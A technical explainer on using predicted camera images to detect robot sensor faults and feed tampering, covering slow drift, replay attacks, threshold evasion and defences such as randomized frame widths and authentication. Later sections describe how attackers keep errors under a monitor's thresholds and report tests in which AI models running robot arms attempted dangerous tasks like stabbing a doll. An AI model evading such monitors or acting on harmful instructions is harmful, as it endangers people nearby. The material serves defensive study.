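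Test movements can also be dangerous. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents involving people and robots, in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60%. A robot that moved at unpredictable times to test its camera could cause more such incidents. It would be safer for the robot to test its camera by slowly starting a movement that people nearby already expect.

### A slipping camera mount

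Suppose the same camera's mount loosens and slips by 0.01 degrees per frame. The picture shifts by about an extra 0.1 pixels per frame, and half a pixel of noise easily hides that. After 300 frames, or ten seconds, the camera is 3 degrees out of line and the picture has moved by 32 pixels. A robot reaching for an object a metre away could miss by 5 centimetres.

A slip of 0.1 pixels per frame leaves little error in a one-step check, because each prediction starts from the latest frame, which already contains all the earlier slip. If the forecast starts from an older frame, the error includes all the slip since that frame.

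| Forecast starts from | Error caused by the slip | Error ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|
| The previous frame | 0.1 pixels | 0.2 |
| 30 frames earlier (1 second) | 3.2 pixels | 6.4 |
| 300 frames earlier (10 seconds) | 32 pixels | 64 |

The last column assumes that the noise stays at half a pixel, which is optimistic for a long forecast.

Adding up one-step errors, as CUSUM does, works much better if the monitor keeps their direction. Over 300 frames, the slip adds up to 32 pixels, while independent noise typically adds up to about 9. But many scores square each error first, which discards its direction. The slip then raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.26, and chance variation in a 300-frame average is nearly twice that increase.

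Once the mount stops slipping, both methods eventually fail to detect the fault. The camera is still 3 degrees out of line, but each new frame is consistent with the last. To find the misalignment, the monitor needs a fixed reference, such as the known position of a part of the robot in the image.

Sensor mounts move in practice. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) lists vibration, repeated heating and cooling, and mounting tolerances as causes of misalignment between a vehicle's camera and its laser scanner. *RoboCap* (2026) describes a multi-camera device that records first-person data for robot learning and loses calibration in the field for similar reasons. For an object 65 centimetres away, a one-pixel error in the offset between two camera views changes the estimated distance by about a centimetre. The device corrects the drift in each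 session by matching natural features across images.

Heat and vibration would usually move a camera much more slowly than in the example. At 0.01 degrees per minute, a 3-degree error takes five hours to develop, and no useful image forecast is based on frames from five hours earlier.

Tests on other sensors confirm that slow faults are hard to detect. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) added a drift of 2.5°C to readings from a building's temperature sensor over two days. A standard detector flagged only 111 of 1,032 faulty readings, or 11%. It was better at detecting a sudden, constant error, even though that error was smaller.

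In *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), a slowly growing error in a drone's motion sensors at first left the residuals within normal bounds. A separate measure of the drone's stability gave a warning an average of 6.8 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable. Neither test used camera images.

### A history that is already abnormal

A sudden fault can also stop producing errors after a short time. If a drop of oil lands on the lens, the first smeared image differs from the prediction. But the next prediction is based on a history of frames that includes the smear, so it will probably show the smear in the same place. Once every frame in the history contains the smear, it may add almost nothing to the error. If the oil was there when the robot started, the error may never be large.

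Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an abnormal history may weaken their score, which may help explain why their fixed-camera monitor missed most unfamiliar starting positions. A freeze differs somewhat from a smear, because the unchanging picture remains inconsistent with the robot's commands to move.

Shalyga, Filonov and Lavrentyev (2018), in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network*, ran into the same problem in a test plant with 51 sensor and control signals. Their best model used 200 seconds of data for each forecast, but one attack lasted about ten hours, so for most of that attack the model was forecasting from abnormal data alone. They also found that models forecasting the moments directly after their input tended to copy the last values, so they left a gap between the input and the forecast, 50 seconds long in their best model.

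A model given several past frames may use abnormal motion in those frames to predict that it will continue. *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) avoids this by predicting surveillance video from one frame, but a single frame contains no direct information about speed. A robot's commands can partly make up for this by indicating how its camera will move, but they don't indicate how a passing car will move.

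Engineers can also keep an alarm active until someone has checked the camera, so that the robot does not resume work just because the error has fallen. Another option is to add a score that judges each image without reference to earlier ones. When Huang and colleagues added one for the wrist camera, detection rose from 95.6% to 97.2%, and false alarms rose from two to three in 80 successful runs. Such a score may catch a smear that was there from the start, but a frozen image can still look normal.

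### Unpredictable surroundings

Large prediction errors are normal in a crowd because people turn, stop and step out from behind each other. Suppose the average error is 2 in an empty corridor and 10 in a busy station, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3. A single threshold set three standard deviations above the station's average would be 19. If a dirty lens adds 6 to the error, the average rises to 8 in the corridor and 16 in the station, so the monitor usually misses the fault in both places.

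Separate thresholds would solve the problem in the corridor, where the limit would be 3.5, but the limit in the station would still be 19. Dividing the error by the model's predicted uncertainty has much the same effect, because it makes the monitor more sensitive in quiet places without making the crowd easier to predict.

Shalyga and colleagues give less weight to signals that are hard to forecast. A camera monitor that did the same would rely more on walls and floors than on people. A smear across the whole lens would still affect the walls, but the monitor would be more likely to miss a fault confined to the part of the image where people usually appear.

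A frozen camera could make the prediction error unusually small, because repeated copies of one frame may be easy to predict, whereas a working camera in a crowd would keep producing errors. An alarm that responds only to large errors would miss the freeze. Kong and colleagues use a two-sided test, which rejects an explanation if the average error is either too large or too small for the expected noise. A similar test could detect a frozen camera in a crowd, but not in an empty room, where a working camera also produces small errors.

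### Small but important details

Like the missing needle in the lighting example, a distant pedestrian has little effect on an average over the whole image. The same can happen in a latent. Huang and colleagues' latent is a 16 by 16 grid with eight numbers at each position. If a fault shifts all eight numbers at one position by three standard deviations, it adds 72 to an inverse-transport score that is normally around 2,048, give or take 64, so the increase barely exceeds the normal variation.

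If the monitor scored each position separately, a normal position would average 8 and the faulty one about 80. The highest of 256 normal positions would exceed 35 less than 1% of the time, so the fault would stand out. This calculation assumes that the numbers vary independently, but in real latents they may not. *PATCH* (2026) proposes a monitor for robot manipulation that uses latent patches and the robot's planned actions.

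Shalyga and colleagues keep a single overall score but raise each error to the sixth power before averaging. If one of their 51 signals has an error of 5 and the others have a normal error of 1, the ordinary average is only 8% above normal, but the average of the sixth powers is about 307 times its normal value. However, this also means a single noisy signal can more easily cause a false alarm.

A better score does not help if the model never learned to represent the detail. *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024) reports that Dreamer-type models had trouble predicting the position of targets less than five pixels across. The training objective gave more weight to larger parts of the image. Greatly increasing the target's weight during training improved its reconstruction and let the agent learn its task.

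*TaskSense* (2026) likewise argues that decisions usually depend on a small part of the image, while training rewards a model for preserving all of it. *StarWM* (2026) shrank simulated walking figures to a quarter of their usual area and found that the model's 8-by-8 attention grid was too coarse to locate them well.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's decisions and accepts a less accurate background. That suits control, but a camera monitor also needs accurate background predictions. A smear on the lens may be harmless while it covers an empty wall, but it could hide a person after the robot turns.

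### Abnormal images that the model predicts well

A model trained only on normal images may still predict or reconstruct some abnormal ones accurately. The clearest evidence is a proof in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from its training data.

Suppose all the normal data lie on a diagonal line between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The autoencoder can store each point as one number, its position along the line. It then reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly, because that point is on the extension of that line. A point at (1, −1) is much closer to the normal data but produces a large error. Bouman and Heskes show that common non-linear networks can behave similarly outside the range of their training data.

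They also trained an image autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for abnormal images that it reconstructed well. One image that did not clearly resemble any of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal image was 8.47. No threshold could flag the abnormal image without also flagging every normal one. The problem appeared in some networks but not others, depending on the digits and the random starting point, and it sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next.

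Bouman and Heskes searched for the worst cases, so their result does not show how often an accidental fault would cause one. They recommend a similar search before anyone relies on an autoencoder. For a camera monitor, engineers could also add blur, smears and delays to recorded runs and check that the score rises.

Prediction is harder than reconstruction because the model does not receive the image it has to produce. In *Anomaly Detection in Video Using Predictive Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016), a model trained on pedestrians reconstructed a small vehicle better than it predicted the vehicle in future frames. In its predictions, the vehicle gradually came to look like a pedestrian. But *Multi-Task Learning based Video Anomaly Detection with Attention* (2022) warns that a large network trained on normal motion can also learn to predict abnormally fast motion.

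Action-conditioned world models can have a related problem. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that pixel error had an AUC below 0.5 in 7 of 24 altered control tasks, meaning it tended to be lower in the altered runs than in the normal ones. When they added strong noise to a simulated humanoid task, pixel error had an AUC of 0.372, but Bayesian surprise from the same model detected the change with an AUC of at least 0.99. Their pixel error compares two decoded images, so if the decoder leaves the noise out of both, they can match even though the real image is badly corrupted.

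### The cost of a longer forecast

Predicting from an older frame helps with slow faults and abnormal histories, but detection takes time. If the threshold in the slipping-mount example is 2 pixels, the camera has to slip for 19 frames, or about 0.6 seconds, before the error crosses it. A slip ten times slower would take more than six seconds to detect, and the prediction would have to start from a frame at least that old.

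The model's own errors also accumulate. The monitor makes the comparison afterwards, so it can use the commands that the robot actually issued, but it still has to predict what everything else in the scene did. Whether a longer forecast helps depends on how the errors grow:

- If they are random and independent, they grow with the square root of the number of steps. Over 30 frames they become about 5.5 times as large, while the effect of the slip becomes 30 times as large, so the longer forecast helps.
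- If the model always misplaces the scene by 0.1 pixels per frame in the same direction, its error grows as fast as the slip and the longer forecast gains nothing.
- If each error makes the next one larger, a longer forecast can hide the slip.

*Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes one model's 64-step forecast in which an object in the robot's grip was missing from steps 28 to 40 and reappeared only in the basket where the robot was meant to put it. A monitor using that forecast might raise a false alarm because the real object was still visible. An alarm threshold high enough to prevent this could make the monitor miss a real drop.

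Very short forecasts can miss slow changes. Huang and colleagues found that the length of the forecast affected detection more than the length of the history or the amount of training data. Engineers could run several forecasts at once, with a short one for sudden faults and a longer one for slow changes. Each would need its own threshold, and the combined false alarm limit would be the sum of the individual limits, as it is with two cameras.

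The delay a robot can tolerate depends partly on when the fault begins. In one set of Suh and colleagues' simulated tasks, both robot policies failed every time the wrist camera froze at the start. When it froze only after the gripper had closed, one policy completed 69.3% of the tasks and the other completed 26.0%.

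## How does the check hold up when someone tampers with the camera feed?

An attacker can search for camera faults that the monitor misses, while an accidental fault escapes it only by chance. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the camera faults in a test. The other 5% may be rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows how the monitor works can cause one of them every time. Calibrating the alarm threshold on successful runs doesn't help, because it limits only the false alarm rate.

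An attacker can also use false images that look normal. A replay attack replaces the live feed with earlier recordings from the same camera, so a monitor that checks each frame separately doesn't detect it. The attack may still cause a large prediction error if the recording doesn't match the robot's current commands. But many robots repeat the same task all day, and an old recording of that task may match those commands closely.

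### Where the false image comes from

Some attackers interfere from outside the camera. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) cites several attacks in which researchers placed or projected images in front of a car's camera. An image that appears suddenly should raise the prediction error, as a hand over the lens would. Signs with misleading text, which researchers tested on a small robotic car in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), are a borderline case. The sign may change what the robot does, but there is no sensor anomaly to detect because the camera correctly shows a sign that is really there.

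Other attackers insert false data into the network between the camera and the robot's computer. They can replace all or part of the picture without going near the lens. Robot software often does little to stop them. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that the Robot Operating System, a common software framework, is known to be vulnerable to injected messages and to programs that join without authentication.

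A third method makes small changes to an image that mislead a neural network but that a person would hardly notice. Attackers can introduce these changes through the computer network, and *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that they can also create them physically. This method is the hardest of the three to detect with a plain prediction error, because the false image is almost identical to the real one.

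### Robots that act on altered video

*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, uses the term visual manipulation for attacks that change what a robot sees rather than what someone tells it to do. Robocurve, a company that tests robot AI, measured the effect in November 2026. Its researchers gave five AI models dangerous instructions, such as to stab a doll or pour water into a toaster, and showed them unaltered, blurred or falsified video. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the number of runs in which the models attempted the task:

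| Video | Attempts in 300 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Falsified to look harmless | 291 | 97% |

In Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), each model controlled two robot arms using three low-resolution cameras and repeated each of the five tasks 12 times per type of video. The falsified video replaced the doll with an apple and the toaster with a pot. A model that accepts an instruction to stab an apple is judging the image correctly, so the 97% mainly shows how convincing the false images were. The blurred video is more worrying because it imitated a clouded lens and had nearly as large an effect.

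The 27% figure depends heavily on the test. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes an earlier Robocurve test with unaltered video. Across four dangerous tasks that did not involve a doll, two leading models attempted the task in 158 of 160 runs, so altered video could hardly have made the results worse.

Tampering can also make a robot fail at ordinary work. *PASA-KV* (2026) tested a robot arm whose policy was a world action model, which predicts future video and chooses movements. The strongest attack changed only the head camera's image. The robot failed all ten runs on each of three tasks, even though the wrist camera's image was correct throughout.

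Neither experiment included a monitor that compares predicted and observed images. Such a monitor might detect the doll turning into an apple halfway through a run. But if the apple is there from the first frame and moves as an apple would, the model's predictions would probably match the tampered images, and the monitor would have little mismatch to detect.

### Comparing the robot's choices instead of the images

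Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, developed an early defence against the third method, small changes that mislead a network. Their action-conditioned model predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy then chooses an action twice, once from the observed frame and once from the predicted frame, and the monitor measures how much the two choices differ:

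D = Σₐ |π(a | x) − π(a | x̂)|

Here x is the observed frame, x̂ is the predicted frame, and π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. If D exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the policy chooses left, right and no movement with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 given the observed frame, and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 given the predicted frame. D is then 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. The pixel error could still be tiny. Lin and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. The harmless lighting change in the earlier pixel-error example was more than twice as large.

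Researchers tested a frame-prediction method on policies for five Atari games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, they trained the frame predictor on a million frames, then attacked half of the time steps with three kinds of attack. The method compared favourably with three single-frame detectors in all five games, and it could still identify an attack lasting 200 frames. During an attack, the agent could act on the predicted frame and keep much of its performance.

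These results depend on the attacker knowing the policy but not the defence. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier frames may also contain false data, but they expect this to have little effect on the predictor because the attack targets the policy. They left physical robots to future work.

Research suggests that the check is hard to rely on when someone tampers with the camera feed. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) found that altered video frames alone could control the robot demonstrations a world model generates. *BadWAM* (2026) found that agreement between a model's predicted future and its chosen action is unreliable under attack. An attacker who knows about the predictor can try to mislead both it and the robot's policy.

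Real surroundings create another problem that is largely absent from the games. If a pedestrian steps into a car's path, the predicted frame may show an empty road while the observed frame shows the pedestrian. The policy would continue based on the predicted frame but brake based on the observed one, so D is large and the monitor reports an attack. If the car then acted on the predicted frame, it would not brake for the pedestrian.

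### Replayed recordings in a braking test

*Real-time detection of deception attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2023) tested replay attacks on a simulated emergency braking system. A neural network estimated the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and a controller used that estimate and the car's speed to choose the braking force. The attacker replaced the images so that the obstacle appeared further away than it was, which could make the car brake too gently and crash.

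Their monitor encodes each image into a latent, predicts later latents with a recurrent network, and decodes them into images. It makes forecasts for up to N frames ahead, so every new image can be compared with N forecasts, each from a different earlier frame:

αₜ,ₖ = ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ,ₖ‖²

Here x̂ₜ,ₖ is the forecast for time t that the model made k frames earlier. Forecasts from further back are less accurate, so the monitor compares each error only with errors from normal runs at the same value of k. The p-value is the share of those normal errors that are at least as large as the observed error.

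The monitor then combines the N p-values:

Mₜ = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₜ,ₖ^(ε−1) dε

M grows when many of the conformal p-values are small. With ten forecasts, M is about 0.2 if every p-value is 0.5 and about 38 if every one is 0.1. A CUSUM test on M triggers the alarm. The monitor calculates the p-values from individual frames, so they do not guarantee a false alarm rate per run.

Cai and Koutsoukos used 80 normal runs for training and 20 for calibration. Each run lasted about ten seconds and used the same stretch of road and the same obstacle. They tested 100 new normal runs and 100 runs of each attack, with the attack starting four to five seconds in. The table shows results for forecasts of up to 20 frames, or one second.

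| Images during the attack | Attacks missed | False alarms in normal runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier segment played forwards | 0 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.01 seconds |
| Earlier images played backwards | 3 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.8 seconds |
| Same frame repeated | 18 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.7 seconds |
| Images played at half speed | 76 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 1.2 seconds |

The forward replay was easy to detect because the obstacle jumped back to an earlier distance. A detector that checked whether single frames resembled the training images missed 71 to 83 of these attacks, depending on its settings. The backward replay began without a jump, so the monitor needed more time to detect it.

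The half-speed feed was the only one the check usually missed. Changing the settings did not help, and one version that raised 14 false alarms still missed 76 attacks. Cai and Koutsoukos say only that the car appears to slow down. The check probably misses the attack because a car is supposed to slow down in a braking test. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and is 40 metres from an obstacle. If it doesn't brake, it is 20 metres away after two seconds, but the half-speed images show a distance of 30 metres. A car that brakes evenly to a stop over the same two seconds also ends up 30 metres away. The false images therefore resemble a normal run with harder braking.

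The monitor in this experiment used only images, so it had no information about whether the controller had commanded hard or gentle braking. An action-conditioned model would predict that the obstacle approaches quickly after a gentle braking command and might detect the half-speed feed, but Cai and Koutsoukos did not test this. The feed also showed each image twice, so a check for repeated frames should have detected this version of the tampering.

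Without commands as input, the same monitor detected 82 of 100 frozen feeds, while Huang and colleagues' model, also without them, detected only two of ten freezes on a surgical robot. One likely reason is that a surgical instrument often pauses, but a car approaching an obstacle is nearly always moving, so an unchanging picture is suspicious whatever the command. Another reason may be that some of the braking forecasts began well before the freeze.

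Cai and Koutsoukos did give their model the commands in a second experiment, a simulated car race that the monitor viewed from above. The attacker changed the commands on their way to the car and left the images alone. With one setting and forecasts of up to 20 frames, the monitor detected 82 of 100 attacks and raised 7 false alarms in 100 normal runs, so predicted images can expose false commands. Neither experiment tested whether a model given the commands can detect a false camera feed, which is the case that matters most here.

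Even the successful results include too many errors for everyday driving. A false alarm rate of 12% in ten-second runs would make a car brake or call for help very often. Cai and Koutsoukos say the error rates are not low enough to guarantee safety. They also think small changes designed to mislead a neural network would very likely evade their monitor, because such changes cannot produce a large error.

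### Staying below the threshold

A threshold limits how far a false image can depart from the prediction at any moment, but not how much the errors can add up over time. Suppose a monitor measures how far the scene has shifted since the last frame, with normal noise of half a pixel and a threshold of 1.5 pixels. An attacker who controls the image also controls its noise, and can keep every error at 1.4 pixels in the same direction. After 30 frames, or one second, the errors add up to 42 pixels, which is about 4 degrees for the 640-pixel camera in the turning example. The monitor raises no alarm because each error is below the threshold, just as a one-step check misses a slowly slipping camera mount.

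A longer forecast reduces the error an attacker can add without being detected. If normal errors are random and independent, their total over 30 frames has a standard deviation of about 2.7 pixels, so a threshold of three standard deviations is 8.2 pixels. That is less than a fifth of the 45 pixels that 30 separate checks would allow. This limit applies only to forecasts that start before the attack. With later forecasts, the attacker can add up to another 8 pixels every second, though a fixed reference in the image can limit the total.

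CUSUM also reduces the total error an attacker can introduce without triggering an alarm. With the allowance of 1.5 and threshold of 5 from the earlier example, the errors over 100 steps can add up to at most 155. With a single-frame threshold of 4.5, they could add up to 450.

The monitor can also check whether the errors look random. In normal operation, a good prediction should be too far left about as often as too far right. If the scene is always 1.4 pixels too far right, each error is acceptable on its own, but it is suspicious that they are all in the same direction. If errors were independent, a run of 20 in the same direction would happen by chance about once every ten hours at 30 frames per second. The monitor could therefore detect the example attack after 20 frames, when the scene had moved by 28 pixels.

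The attacker can avoid this alarm only by varying the direction of the false errors, which makes them partly cancel out. The attacker could still make the errors larger in one direction than the other, so the monitor should test their average size as well as their direction. It should also test whether the errors vary as much as usual, because an error of exactly 1.4 pixels in every frame is itself abnormal.

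These tests work less well with learned models, because the models' normal errors can also stay in the same direction for several seconds, which the monitor would flag as an attack.

No statistical test can detect an attacker whose false images produce the same prediction errors as real ones. To make such images, the attacker must know the robot's commands and have a model that predicts its camera view well. In their racing experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos assume that nobody attacks the sensor and command networks at the same time, because such an attacker could completely hide the effects of the attack. A better prediction model does not remove this limit, so engineers need information that the attacker doesn't have.

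### Random camera settings

A setting that changes unpredictably and visibly affects the image can help the check detect tampering. Peri and Wool developed this idea for cars with driver assistance. In their hypothetical attack, a thief wants the car to stop safely so that he can rob it. He inserts a picture of a stop sign or red light into the camera's video, which causes the car's software to stop the car.

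Peri and Wool first tried detectors that only observe the video stream, so none of them used the car's commands to predict the camera's view. Some checked frame numbers and timestamps, while others looked for abnormal colours or movement in the images. The video came from a test car and a public collection. The detectors worked against simple attacks, but slightly more skilled attackers could evade them quite easily.

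Their alternative changes the width of every frame by a few pixels at random. The car's computer tells the camera which width to use and checks that the next image has it. An attacker who doesn't know the width has to guess, and a wrong guess also distorts the inserted sign because the camera sends the picture as one long sequence of rows. If the guess is off by 4 pixels, each row of the sign shifts 4 pixels relative to the row above. Over 50 rows, the shift adds up to about 200 pixels, and the sign-recognition software no longer finds a stop sign.

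The best result any attack achieved was a false stop sign that lasted 0.2 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of success. Stopping the car would take about 2.5 seconds. The distortion is useful in addition to the alarm because this thief wants the car to stop, and an alarm that stopped it would help him.

The defence assumes that the attacker cannot read or change the instructions to the camera. It also assumes that he cannot capture, alter and send on the current frame in time, so he has to prepare his changes using earlier frames. Faster equipment could weaken the second assumption. Changing the width would not reveal a picture projected in front of the lens, because the camera would record it at the correct width.

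Small random movements of the robot can also help detect a replayed recording. Cai and Koutsoukos mention earlier methods that add an extra control signal to detect replay attacks. Suppose a robot turns half a degree to the left or right at random. An old recording has a 1 in 2 chance of matching each turn and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten in a row. An action-conditioned model suits this test because it already predicts the effect of each command. The attacker must be unable to read the commands in time, and the robot must be able to make the extra movements without endangering anyone.

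### Authenticated links and independent sensors

Cryptography can protect the connection more directly. The camera and the computer share a secret key, which the camera uses to calculate a short code from each image and its frame number. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the codes differ. Changing even one pixel changes the code, and an old image has the wrong frame number. Peri and Wool describe a car-industry standard, Secure Onboard Communication, that adds authentication and protection against replays to a vehicle's internal networks. They wanted their own defence to work with existing cameras and software, so they did not use cryptography.

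Authentication assumes that the key stays secret and that the attacker has not taken control of the camera. It proves where an image came from, but not that the image is correct. An old picture that a frozen camera sends with a new frame number would pass, as would an image taken through a dirty lens or an image of a projected stop sign. Authentication and prediction therefore detect different problems, and a robot can use both.

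Comparing the camera with independent sensors can expose false images that have passed the other checks. Cai and Koutsoukos chose not to rely on such comparisons because they require some sensors to be free from attack, and combining more sensors may give attackers more places to interfere. *From bits to atoms* describes attacks on satellite positioning, laser scanners and the landmarks robots navigate by. Zollicoffer and colleagues' sensor-selection method favours the least surprising inputs, so an attacker who can make a false feed agree with the prediction could also mislead it.

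Another sensor is not enough if the robot doesn't compare its data with the camera's. The arm in *PASA-KV* failed even though it had a correct wrist view. Peri and Wool argue that additional sensors would not defeat their false stop sign, because many cars, as a safety precaution, respond to a confident detection from a single sensor. Requiring two sensors to agree would make the false sign less effective, but it could make the car ignore a real hazard that only one sensor detected.
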